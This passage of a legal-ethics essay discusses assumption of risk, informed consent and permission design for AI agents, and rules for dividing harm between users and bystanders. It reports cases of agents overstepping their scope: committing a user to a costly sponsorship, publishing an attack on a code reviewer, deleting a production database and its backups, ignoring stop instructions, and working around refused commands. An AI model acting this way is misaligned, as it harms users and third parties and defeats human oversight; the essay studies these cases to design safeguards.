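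Negligence law leaves residual harm with the victim, so the owner would lose a negligence suit over it whether or not they had accepted the risk. The owner's consent changes the result only if the deployer was careless or the claim is in strict liability, where the *Restatement* also allows assumption of risk as a defence.

But a deployer cannot treat every failing of its agent as an inherent risk of using agents. In *Branco v. Kearny Moto Park, Inc* (1995), the California Court of Appeal held that a BMX track had a duty not to use jumps whose design posed an extreme risk of injury, even though some falls are part of the sport.

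Simons thinks the traditional defence covers far too much, because people can knowingly go ahead despite a danger without wanting it. He would consider keeping the defence for people who prefer the careless option, such as a passenger who urges the driver to speed, and for people who insist on dealing with the defendant, such as a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. A user who asks a deployer to remove an agent's confirmation step because it slows the work down resembles the passenger, but a user who merely puts up with an agent that has no such step does not.

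### Knowing the risks of an opaque system

Stein points out that early adopters of a new technology clearly meet only one of the two main requirements. They are eager to use it, so their choice is plainly voluntary, but they know little about what can go wrong. The early electricity cases show how much the claimant's background can matter. In 1909 a Montana court held that a carpenter who died of an electric shock had not assumed the risk, while in 1919 a North Carolina court held that an electrician with over ten years' experience had.

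Even experts may not know the dangers of an AI system. Stein describes three sources of ignorance: the training data may hide some risks, researchers often do not know what rules the system has formed, and the system may encounter a situation unlike anything in its training. Her example is a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. If researchers discover such gaps only when something goes wrong, users cannot be expected to appreciate them beforehand.

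This argument, taken to its conclusion, would deny the defence to every maker of AI. Stein does not go that far, because people can know a technology's risks without understanding how it works. Most airline passengers cannot explain a jet engine, but they know that planes sometimes crash. Users of AI can learn about its dangers from experience, other people's accounts or certification. A company that wants the defence also has a reason to disclose more, and Stein would strengthen that incentive with rules borrowed from informed consent in medicine.

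Whether a user knew about a danger can depend on how a court describes it. In a case that Yao takes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay that, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He very probably knew that an agent might misjudge a task, but he may not have known that it might commit him to a large payment without asking.

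### From the private user to the bystander

Stein considers AI injuries in five settings, and exposure to the risk is generally less voluntary the further the injured person is from the decision to use the AI. A defendant's case is strongest against a private user, who chose the product. Guests in the user's home chose to visit, but they may not have chosen to deal with the device or even known it was there.

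Stein compares guests to passengers in early motor cars. Wisconsin courts once held that passengers who noticed careless driving and did not protest had assumed the risk. They abandoned that approach in 1962, largely because car insurance had spread.

A customer's choice may have even less to do with AI. By 2019, Walmart had stock-checking robots in 350 stores. Shoppers chose to enter those stores, but Stein doubts that this means they chose to engage with the robots, which many would not have expected.

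Employees often have no practical alternative to accepting a risk, because they could lose their jobs if they refuse. Workers' compensation schemes usually prevent them from suing their employers, but they can still sue manufacturers. The results of these suits vary with what the worker did. One man, against his training, bypassed every safety precaution to repair a machine with a robotic arm, and the court held that he had assumed the risk. In another case, an electrician put his ladder too close to a robot under repair and ignored a warning to move it, and the robot knocked him off. He won more than $3.5 million. The jury attributed only 2% of the fault to him, partly because the supervisor on duty knew little about robots.

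The defence is weakest against bystanders, because people do not agree to a risk merely by being in public. Stein's examples include a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona, and two people in a Chinese shopping mall who were on an escalator when a robot moved onto it and fell on them.

This ordering also fits software agents, but the person who types the instructions is often an employee whose firm has told them to use the agent. The firm is then the user, since it chose to use the agent and the agent acts for it. The firm's acceptance of the risk should not count against the employee, who may be no freer to refuse than the man with the hatchets.

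### What courts have said about bystanders

One of the cases Stein cites for excluding bystanders, *Barr v. Rivinius* (Illinois, 1978), provides weaker support than it seems to. A road worker was watching a truck with his back to an asphalt spreader, which a road grader was pushing at about one mile an hour. A wheel crushed his leg, and he lost it below the knee. The appeal judges reasoned that assumption of risk requires both knowledge and use, because someone using a product can stop when they learn that it is dangerous. A bystander has no such control, and the judges found it "difficult to visualize" a case in which the defence would apply to one.

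They still ruled against him because they thought that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the accident, and that inattention by the worker or the grader's driver, rather than the machine's design, had caused it. The remark about bystanders therefore did not decide the case, but the reason behind it is good and applies directly to the stranger on the server, who cannot switch off the owner's agent.

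In the fireworks cases, liability depends on whether the injured person had come to watch. In *Scanlon v. Wedger* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1892), a shell exploded at a display in a public square and injured several people near the ropes. The jury found that the man firing it had taken reasonable care. The majority held that people who had come to watch accepted the risk of such an accident, but added that "different reasons would be applicable" to an ordinary traveller on the road. Two judges dissented because they saw no evidence that the spectators knew the mortars might explode and hurt them.

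In *Bradley v. Andrews*, an 1879 Vermont Supreme Court case, a thirteen-year-old lowered his Roman candle towards a crowd and hit another boy. Stein cites the case for the rule that people who did not intend to watch a display do not assume its risks. But the injured boy was in the crowd that the fireworks had attracted, and the defendant argued that standing there was careless. The court rejected this argument because it would make anyone shot in the street partly to blame for being there.

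A firm that rents space on a shared server is more like the traveller than the spectator, because it is there on its own business. Other cases are harder to classify. Yao describes an incident from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom and had not reviewed the post. Someone who reviews strangers' code can expect some rude replies, but it would stretch the idea of acceptance a long way to include a public attack that no human had read before it was published.

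In *Baker v. Chrysler*, the court wrote that "even bystanders" are subject to the defence, but the case does not support holding them to someone else's choices. The pedestrian had been walking along a dark street, facing a car with its headlights on, when he turned and jogged across in front of it. The jury could conclude that he had accepted the risk of being hit by stepping into the road, not because the driver had decided to drive. *Baker* might apply if the stranger learned that the owner's agent was spreading faults and then moved more data onto the same server, but that does not happen in the example.

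### Accepting one's own risk and owing others

In each of these cases, the question was whether the injured person should get less, and that is the only question assumption of risk can settle. If the user assumed the risk, that is a reason to leave the user's own losses with the user, such as the $4,000 lost when the shop goes offline. It cannot reduce the stranger's claim for $30,000, because the stranger did not accept the risk. The user's acceptance also cannot create a claim for the stranger, which must rest on negligence, strict liability or some other rule.

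Assumption of risk has a narrow effect even on people who did accept a risk. The *Restatement* gives the example of a passenger who knowingly gets into a car with an incompetent driver and is hurt in a collision that another driver's negligence helped to cause. In a state that keeps the full defence, the passenger cannot recover from the incompetent driver but can still recover reduced damages from the other driver. The no-duty form is similarly limited. The rule in the Supreme Court of California's *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a case about a bumper-car ride, concerns what operators and participants owe to "other participants", and the stranger on the server is not taking part in anything.

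A user sued by a stranger may not be able to blame the agent either. Yao notes that a recent California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a standalone defence. But the law does not determine who should pay.

What the user knew can still matter to a stranger's claim, as evidence of carelessness. Suppose the owner had read that the agent's faults sometimes spread to neighbouring firms, and could have prevented this by changing a setting, but left it alone. That knowledge would help to show that the owner had accepted the risk if the owner sued the deployer, but it would help to show that the owner had been careless if the stranger sued the owner. The owner would then be liable to the stranger for carelessness, which doesn't require one person to be able to consent to a risk on another's behalf.

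When nobody was careless, making the user pay for the stranger's loss needs a further argument. It might start from the benefit the user gets, the risk they create or the choice they had.

Courts have used benefit to explain why people bear their own losses. In a 1939 case that Stein cites, a Wisconsin court held that guests who take a chance on known dangers, rather than give up the benefits of the ride, must bear the consequences. Extending this reasoning to a stranger's loss would require showing that the user gained by exposing the stranger to the risk, and gained enough to justify paying for the whole loss. Option B saves the owner only $4,000, so benefit is a better argument for a shared fund like the one Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose than for charging one unlucky owner $30,000. Benefit also supports charging the deployer if the deployer earns a fee from every installation.

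The dissent in *Scanlon* contains an early argument that whoever creates a risk should bear it. Justice Morton wrote that someone who chooses a public highway for a dangerous and unlawful display "assumes the risk of injury". He used the phrase in a new sense, to mean that the exhibitor must answer for harm to others, and his argument depended on the display being unlawful. Strict liability for blasting similarly makes the blaster answer for harm to others, even though blasting is lawful. Extending it to AI agents would require showing that using an agent is more like blasting than driving, which is more plausible for an agent with full control of a shared server than for one that books classes. It would also require showing that the user created the danger, rather than the developer whose software contained the fault.

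The broadest statement about choice comes from *Bradley*. Quoting an earlier Vermont judge, the court said that people who voluntarily do something they have no obligation to do are liable for the injuries it causes "either by carelessness or accident". Taken literally, this would make a careful driver on a Sunday outing strictly liable for every accident. The court did not need so broad a rule, since the boy had lowered a lit firework towards a crowd. Anyone who bases liability on the user's choice would have to show that the user meets Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility, and explain why choosing to use an agent should bring strict liability when most other voluntary acts bring only a duty to take care.

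## Obtaining the user's informed consent to delegation

A user's choice to rely on an agent matters more, both in Kauppinen's argument and in the defence of assumption of risk, if the user knew about the danger and could have refused it. Before an agent starts work, deployers can do much to inform users of the danger and let them refuse it. Medicine already has a procedure for this, informed consent, but patients mostly accept risks to themselves, whereas a user who delegates a task may also put strangers at risk. As with assumption of risk, the user's consent cannot reduce those strangers' claims.

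### A procedure borrowed from medicine

In clinical trials, as Stein describes them, researchers must disclose what a person needs to know, the person must understand it, and taking part must be voluntary. Consent also has a limited scope, so participants can still sue over careless acts that go beyond what they agreed to. Agents need a further step, because an agent may work for months while its tools and tasks change. For the shop owner whose agent installs updates at night, the procedure could run as follows:

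1. Disclose. The deployer tells the owner what the agent will do on the server, what can go wrong and for whom, and what the alternatives are.
2. Check understanding. The owner answers a question about the main risk, such as what happens to the shop if an update fails at night.
3. Obtain a free choice. The owner can refuse, or pick a more limited version, without losing the rest of the service.
4. Fix the scope. The consent names the actions the agent may take, and the system blocks the others.
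5. Renew. The deployer asks again after a set time, and sooner if the agent gains new powers or turns out to fail more often than expected.

American courts use two standards to decide whether a doctor has disclosed enough. Some courts ask what other doctors with the same skills would have told the patient, and others ask what a reasonable patient would have considered in deciding. The patient's standard suits AI agents better, because an industry that discloses little could easily meet a standard based on its own habits.

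Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives, but sellers have no such duty. Stein thinks forcing sellers to tell customers about competitors' products would make little sense. But a deployer can tell the owner that the agent could wait for approval, or that a technician could do the work, without advertising a rival. The owner needs to know this because, according to Kauppinen, people are responsible for a risk only if they had a reasonable alternative.

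### Stein's two proposals

Stein would bring two features of medical consent into assumption of risk. The first is fuller disclosure, so that a company could not easily argue that users accepted a risk it had never explained to them. One of her models is the Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints. A company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their data, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. One employer that had not complied argued that its workers had accepted the risk by taking the job. A court rejected this defence, noting that the "full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known".

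A short notice when users make the choice would serve Stein's purpose better than another page in the manual. She points out that most people do not read terms of service or a 22-page drone manual, and that people who ignored the existing warnings will struggle to prove that another one would have changed their behaviour.

Stein also proposes an objective test of knowledge. Most courts use a subjective test, and she objects that it lets users enjoy a new technology while remaining oblivious to risks that other people understand. She would keep the subjective test for people with specialised knowledge. For everyone else, courts would ask whether a reasonable person would have known and appreciated the risk. Maryland already applies an objective test to open and obvious dangers, and California applies one in sporting cases.

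Taken literally, this division could treat an expert who overlooked a well-known danger more leniently than a novice who did the same, so both should be expected to know at least what a reasonable person would. The test also depends on disclosure. If only the developer knows how often its agent damages other people's systems, a reasonable user would not know. Once the deployer discloses that rate in a clear notice, a user who ignores the notice has a much weaker excuse.

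### Telling users about risks to other people

Product warnings mostly concern dangers to the person using the product. A notice about an agent must also cover harm to bystanders, because the user can often prevent that harm by withholding a permission, and the bystanders can't. The user needs to know four things:

- What kinds of harm the agent can do to others, such as spreading a fault, exposing their data or publishing something false about them.
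- Roughly how often this happens, over a period that the user can picture.
- Which permissions raise the risk, such as sending messages without review or changing settings that other firms share.
- What the agent does when it cannot ask, for example because the user is asleep, as Alice was.

A risk that looks small for a single task can look large over a year. In the server example, 5% of installations develop a fault, so an owner who installs updates weekly should expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 faults a year. If the agent always chose option B, an average of one installation in 200 would harm another firm, and the chance of harming another firm at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%.

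Users cannot easily find out for themselves what they are consenting to. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on the economics of delegation, which studies what goes wrong when people rely on agents who know more than they do. Before using an AI agent, people have limited information about what it can do, especially in a new setting. Afterwards, they may be unable to tell whether it achieved its goal effectively and ethically. Human agents have a legal duty to tell the people they act for any facts that they know, or should know, those people would want. This duty is difficult to apply to software because scientists have not settled what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Kolt adds that AI systems can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information.

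The user's instructions leave further gaps. Kolt's example is an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction does not specify the platform, the kinds of transaction or the customers to target, so the agent must interpret it. A human agent in this position must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

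A deployer can tell users what failures it has recorded, what the agent's permissions make possible and which actions the system blocks, but it cannot honestly promise how the agent will behave in every case.

### When autonomous mode counts as a waiver

Many agents have an autonomous mode, in which they act without asking for approval. If a product offers a meaningful way to review the agent's actions and the user knowingly gives it up, Yao proposes treating this as a waiver, provided it is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Such a waiver could increase the user's share of the fault or support a defence of assumption of risk. Courts do not currently apply this rule.

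In the server example, the owner's waiver would be informed if the owner knew how often faults occur and what they cost. It would be specific if it covered installing updates at night, rather than anything that might help the shop. It would be proportionate if more dangerous actions required more explicit agreement. Ticking a box might be enough for a change the owner can reverse in the morning, but not for one that could destroy a database.

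In Yao's example, telling an agent to send replies autonomously does not permit it to invent and send defamatory claims about someone. Yao would still regard the product as defective unless it had used detailed warnings, narrower permissions or a fresh check with the user before the agent sent such claims.

### How carefully users approve actions

Programmers hand over more control to an AI agent as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

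Anthropic interprets this as users steadily coming to trust the agent while actively monitoring it, though it adds that some may just have been changing a default setting they did not like. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that participants described giving up on reviewing what agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a need to get on with the work.

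Anthropic's later figures support that explanation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

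The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a business. Even so, the result suggests a late click on "approve" is poor evidence that the user knew about a risk and accepted it. Users were more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Asking the owner once about the plan for the night may therefore make them think more carefully than asking about each of its fifty steps. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely.

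People outside the software industry also approve many unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of controlling a simulated assistant, which 113 such people supervised for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling, went beyond its assigned tasks.

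| How permissions worked | Average number of prompts | Share of extra actions users approved when asked | Share of extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

In the last group, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions when the assistant asked. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for this group only, and the approval rate covers only actions that the participants' rules referred to them. Still, the result suggests that "ask" should not be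 treated as a safeguard, because it postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful. For actions that could seriously harm bystanders, the deployer should either get a firm "never" from the user at the start or block the action itself.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is not a good test of consent.

### Signs that consent has failed

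A single blanket permission at set-up names no particular action and may predate some of the agent's tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompting because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session, so their choice was hardly free.

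In 31 cases, the prompts showed users commands but not their effects on people's files. Even a short, routine-looking command can run a script that contains almost anything, so users could approve one freely and attentively without being informed of what it would do.

Users who approve by habit leave a different record, with long runs without a refusal or approvals given faster than anyone could read the request. Deployers could also test for habitual approval, as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless request that an attentive user would refuse.

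Sometimes an agent accepts terms that its user has never seen. When Heyneman said that he couldn't pay for the Davos sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. Yao asks whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or one that the agent chose and never showed him. Heyneman's general request for meetings should not count as consent to a five-figure payment. A commitment in an agent's log with no sign that the user saw the terms first suggests that the agent acted without informed consent.

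An agent can also exceed a scope that seemed clear. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. With a single request to the hosting company, Railway, the agent deleted the database and all the backups at the same level in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

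When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent's output included "you never asked me to delete anything" and stated that the agent had been trying to fix a login credential mismatch, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Such text is weak evidence of why an agent acted, for the reasons Kolt gives. But a destructive action that the user's instructions neither mention nor require is a strong sign that the agent has exceeded its scope.

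Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* explains that Railway's system allowed destructive requests without confirmation and stored backups on the same volume as the original data. Three months of reservations seemed lost until Railway helped bring about what PC Gamer's *Here we go again* called a happy ending. The car rental companies that depended on the reservations had a contract with PocketOS, but they had not necessarily agreed to its use of a coding agent.

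PocketOS shows why consent to a limited task needs matching technical limits. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Blocking one command may not be enough either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent may find another way to do what the user has just refused. The scope should therefore rule out results, such as the loss of a backup, as well as particular commands.

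### Permission that belongs to someone else

Even a well-informed user cannot give permission that only someone else can give. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity at first seemed to confirm this. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agent out, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against hacking. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

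The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, set the order aside on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), wrote that on these facts the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and the agent was a tool, not a person who could access anything in the legal sense. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

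The case is therefore no longer authority for the view that a customer's permission was not enough. It does not refute that view either, because the judges decided the appeal on who had accessed the computers and did not need to decide whose permission counted. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), gives the view better support. Power's users had agreed to share its promotion through Facebook, but the court held Power liable for continuing to cause such messages to be sent after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power itself had accessed Facebook.

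The August ruling creates a problem for users, because if the customer is the one who accesses a website through an agent, the customer may also be responsible for sending the agent where the website's owner has forbidden it to go. The shop owner should therefore check that the hosting company allows agents on the server, but the hosting company's permission does not replace permission from the other firms on the server.

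### A specimen notice for the server example

This notice assumes that the deployer has set the agent to take the owner's shop offline (option A) whenever a fault occurs and the agent cannot ask. It also assumes weekly updates and a hosting company that allows agents.

> Our agent will install updates for your shop at night, when it cannot ask you questions, on a server that other firms also use. About 5 in 100 installations develop a fault, so with weekly updates you should expect two or three faults a year. Each time, the agent will take your shop offline, which will cost you about $4,000. If it kept your shop running, about 1 fault in 10 would spread to another firm and cost that firm about $30,000, and you cannot accept this risk for them. The agent may install updates and take your shop offline or restart it, but our system blocks it from deleting backups, spending money, accepting terms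 or changing settings that other firms share. You can instead approve each update yourself during the day, or not use the agent and ask a technician to install updates, without affecting the rest of your service. Before you choose, please tell us in your own words what will happen to your shop if an update fails at 3 a.m., and why. Your agreement lasts for 90 days, and you can withdraw it at any time. We will ask you again sooner if we give the agent new powers or find that faults are more common than we have told you.

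## Setting the agent's rule for cases where someone must lose

The notice to the shop owner was written for an agent that takes the shop offline whenever a fault occurs and it cannot ask. The deployer could instead have told the agent to keep the shop running whatever happened to the neighbours, or to compare the expected losses each time and choose the smaller. The deployer cannot leave the matter open, because an agent with no explicit rule will still either keep the shop running or take it offline when a fault occurs at 3 a.m.

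### Five rules for the server

Option A closes the shop and costs the owner $4,000 for certain. Option B keeps it running and gives another firm a 10% chance of losing $30,000, which is an expected loss of $3,000.

An agent that protects its user chooses option B, because the owner then loses nothing. It would still choose B if the fault were certain to spread, or if the stranger stood to lose $3 million.

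An agent that minimises total expected harm also chooses B, since $3,000 is less than $4,000. But the two options have the same expected harm if the chance of spreading is 13.3% (4,000 ÷ 30,000). If the true chance is 15% and the agent assumes 10%, it chooses the worse option by its own standard. Few deployers could estimate the chance of a rare software fault that precisely.

Under a cap, the agent counts everyone's losses equally but may not choose an option that could cost any one party more than a fixed amount. With a $10,000 cap, it rejects B, which could cost the stranger $30,000, and chooses A. The cap has to apply to possible losses, since a $10,000 limit on expected losses would allow B. This rule fits Kauppinen's view that many small losses should not outweigh a grave one. It should cover only losses above a minimum probability, perhaps 1%, because almost any action has some tiny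 chance of costing someone $10,000. It also needs a fallback for cases where every option exceeds the cap.

An agent that makes the user bear the harm by default chooses A, as Kauppinen's argument would suggest. Without a limit, though, this rule would have the agent ruin the user to spare a stranger a trivial loss.

The last rule shares the harm, either by weights or by a lottery. With weights, the agent multiplies the stranger's expected loss by some number before comparing it with the user's. It chooses A when the weight times the stranger's $3,000 exceeds the user's $4,000, which requires a weight above about 1.33. Three of the other rules correspond to particular weights. A weight of 0 protects the user, a weight of 1 minimises total harm, and a very large weight sends the harm to the user almost regardless of the cost. Someone who thinks a careful user is slightly responsible for the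 risk should want a weight somewhat above 1.

If a lottery chooses A 60% of the time, the owner's expected loss is 0.6 × $4,000 = $2,400 and the stranger's is 0.4 × $3,000 = $1,200. The total is $3,600, which is $600 more than if the agent always chose B. The stranger also still has a 4% chance of losing $30,000 whenever a fault occurs. These drawbacks may be reasonable to accept when nobody can divide the harm, as in Kauppinen's car crash, but people can divide a $4,000 bill without a lottery.

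Now suppose that the update runs on a quiet night, when closing the shop costs only $2,000.

| Rule | Closing the shop costs $4,000 | Closing the shop costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user | B | B |
| Minimise total expected harm | B | A |
| Count everyone equally, but cap any one party's loss at $10,000 | A | A |
| Send harm to the user by default | A | A |
| Count the stranger's loss 1.2 times | B | A |
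| Count the stranger's loss 2 times | A | A |
| Lottery with a 60% chance of A | Owner $2,400, stranger $1,200 | Owner $1,200, stranger $1,200 |

Harm minimisation and the low weight now favour option A instead of B, because A costs less overall and costs the stranger less. Only the lottery and the rule of protecting the user still allow B. The 60% lottery now happens to give both parties the same expected loss. In the original example, the lottery would have to choose A only three times in seven to do that, and each party's expected loss would be about $1,714.

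So the rules disagree most when the user would lose somewhat more by sparing the stranger than the stranger would lose by being harmed. When the user would lose less, the only reason to harm the stranger is a preference for the user.

### What the debate about self-driving cars adds

Philosophers, regulators and psychologists have argued about this choice for cars in more detail than for any other machine. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Brian Berkey considers the years when automated and human-driven vehicles will share the road. In his Cliffside Road case, a bus driver swerves into the inner lane to avoid an animal just as an automated car comes round the bend. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance that the bus goes over the cliff, killing the driver and all 30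 passengers. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying and, if they survive, a 50% chance of serious injury, but the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely.

On these figures, staying in the lane kills about 28 people on average, while hitting the wall kills fewer than one, even if everyone on the bus dies in the remaining 1% of cases. A car that puts its occupant first would still stay in the lane.

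Berkey's second case, Country Road, shows how such a car can do great harm without being in a crash. An automated SUV meets a stopped car blocking its lane. It can hit a concrete wall, which carries a 2% risk of death and a 30% risk of serious injury for its occupant. Or it can dart across the road, where its occupant risks little more than a minor injury. But this will probably make an oncoming truck swerve into the stopped car, and there is a 63% chance (0.7 × 0.9) that both people in that car will die. The SUV might then drive away undamaged, and accident statistics might not count it as involved. An agent that keeps its user's shop running could build up an equally good record while the faults it causes appear in the neighbours' logs.

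Berkey's principle of Fair Risk Distribution says that carmakers should program their vehicles so that the risks of the road fall equally on everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason, and it takes priority when it conflicts with equality. He expects few conflicts, because people rarely know in advance which position they will occupy in a crash, so a policy of minimising harm spreads the risk fairly evenly. He mentions one exception, a person who regularly drives along a particular road only in the direction that the policy disfavours. On a shared server, that exception is the normal case, because a firm that uses no agent is the third party every night.

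Berkey also suggests that people who choose to ride in vehicles should bear a greater share of the risk than pedestrians, who impose none. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. He does not defend this in detail, and it conflicts with the priority he gives to reducing total harm. In the server example, reducing total harm favours option B, while giving a greater share of the risk to those who impose it favours option A. His principle cannot settle the case until someone decides how much greater that share should be, which amounts to choosing a weight.

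Berkey's main worry is that cars that favor their occupants would move danger from richer people to poorer ones, since automated cars will probably be luxury goods at first. If the only alternative were to have no automated cars, he would accept the defense that even these cars would make everyone safer than they are now. But he thinks firms could sell fairer cars by explaining how safe they are.

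### The German rule about people who are not involved

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up twenty rules for the transport ministry. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under the last sentence of rule 9, parties "involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

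The commission rejected any duty to die for others, so this statement is not an order to sacrifice the passenger, though people sometimes read it that way. It held that protecting oneself is "not per se subordinate" to protecting innocent people. Together, the two statements mean that passengers do not have to give up their lives, but the car may not save them by turning the danger on someone who had no part in creating it. Kauppinen drew a similar line for Sherry, who may perhaps let her car continue towards the sunbather but may not steer it at him.

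The commission's Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". According to the rule's explanation, the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this with vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few. Its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

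Harm minimisation on the server does not meet that condition, because it lowers the owner's losses by raising the risk to the neighbour, who was safer before the agent arrived. Option B also resembles what the last sentence of rule 9 forbids, because it moves the owner's problem onto the neighbour. But the commission was writing about injury and death on the road, so the comparison is weaker when the neighbour can lose only money.

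EU law now contains a binding rule on the same subject. Under the regulation for fully automated vehicles (published on EUR-Lex), the protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of life inside it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change this rule. A manufacturer therefore may not put passengers first, but it may build a car that counts everyone equally, because the rule doesn't require it to put passengers last.

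### What people approve of and what they buy

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to put passengers first. In 2015, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their 2016 paper on the results with annotations.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, participants imagined riding with a co-worker or a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member for the greater good.

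The fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and his co-authors concluded that such a law might delay a safer technology long enough to cost more lives than it saved.

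Average approval for sacrificing a passenger to save only one pedestrian was 23%, which is a problem for anyone who wants harm to fall on the user by default. Jerry and Janey's case also sets one life against one, so most participants would apparently not have sent Jerry into the ravine. This does not refute Kauppinen, whose argument rests on Jerry's choice to use the car, because the surveys did not ask people to consider that choice. But the answers suggest that the public supports saving more lives rather than making users bear the risks they create.

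The participants were paid 25 cents each and did not necessarily represent the American population. Almost none of them could have ridden in the kind of car they were judging, and Bonnefon and his co-authors warned that opinions might change. Berkey notes that people in other societies may answer differently, and cites the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, which collected answers from around the world.

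If buyers prefer cars that put their occupants first, Berkey thinks every carmaker has a duty not to be the first to sell one. Once a competitor does, he thinks the others are probably free to follow, because holding back would no longer protect anyone. He would prefer a law requiring cars to minimise harm, at least roughly. Deployers of AI agents face the same temptation, since an agent that never lets the user's shop go down is easier to sell than one that would close the shop to spare the neighbours.

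### What loyalty to the user permits

Users can fairly expect an agent to be on their side, and in most dealings this harms nobody unfairly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of a used-car sale. The seller is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and has told the agent to keep the lower figure private. A loyal agent does not reveal it when a buyer asks for the lowest price. It also doesn't concede just because the buyer threatens to leave, or hint that the seller is in a hurry. The buyer may pay more as a result, but has no right to the seller's private information.

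*Loyal Agents* (2026) similarly defines loyalty as control over information. The agent must not leak facts that the other side could exploit or let the other side manipulate it. Training small models on this definition reduced leaks in single exchanges by 31 to 44 percentage points. An agent can be loyal in this sense without lying to anyone or damaging anything.

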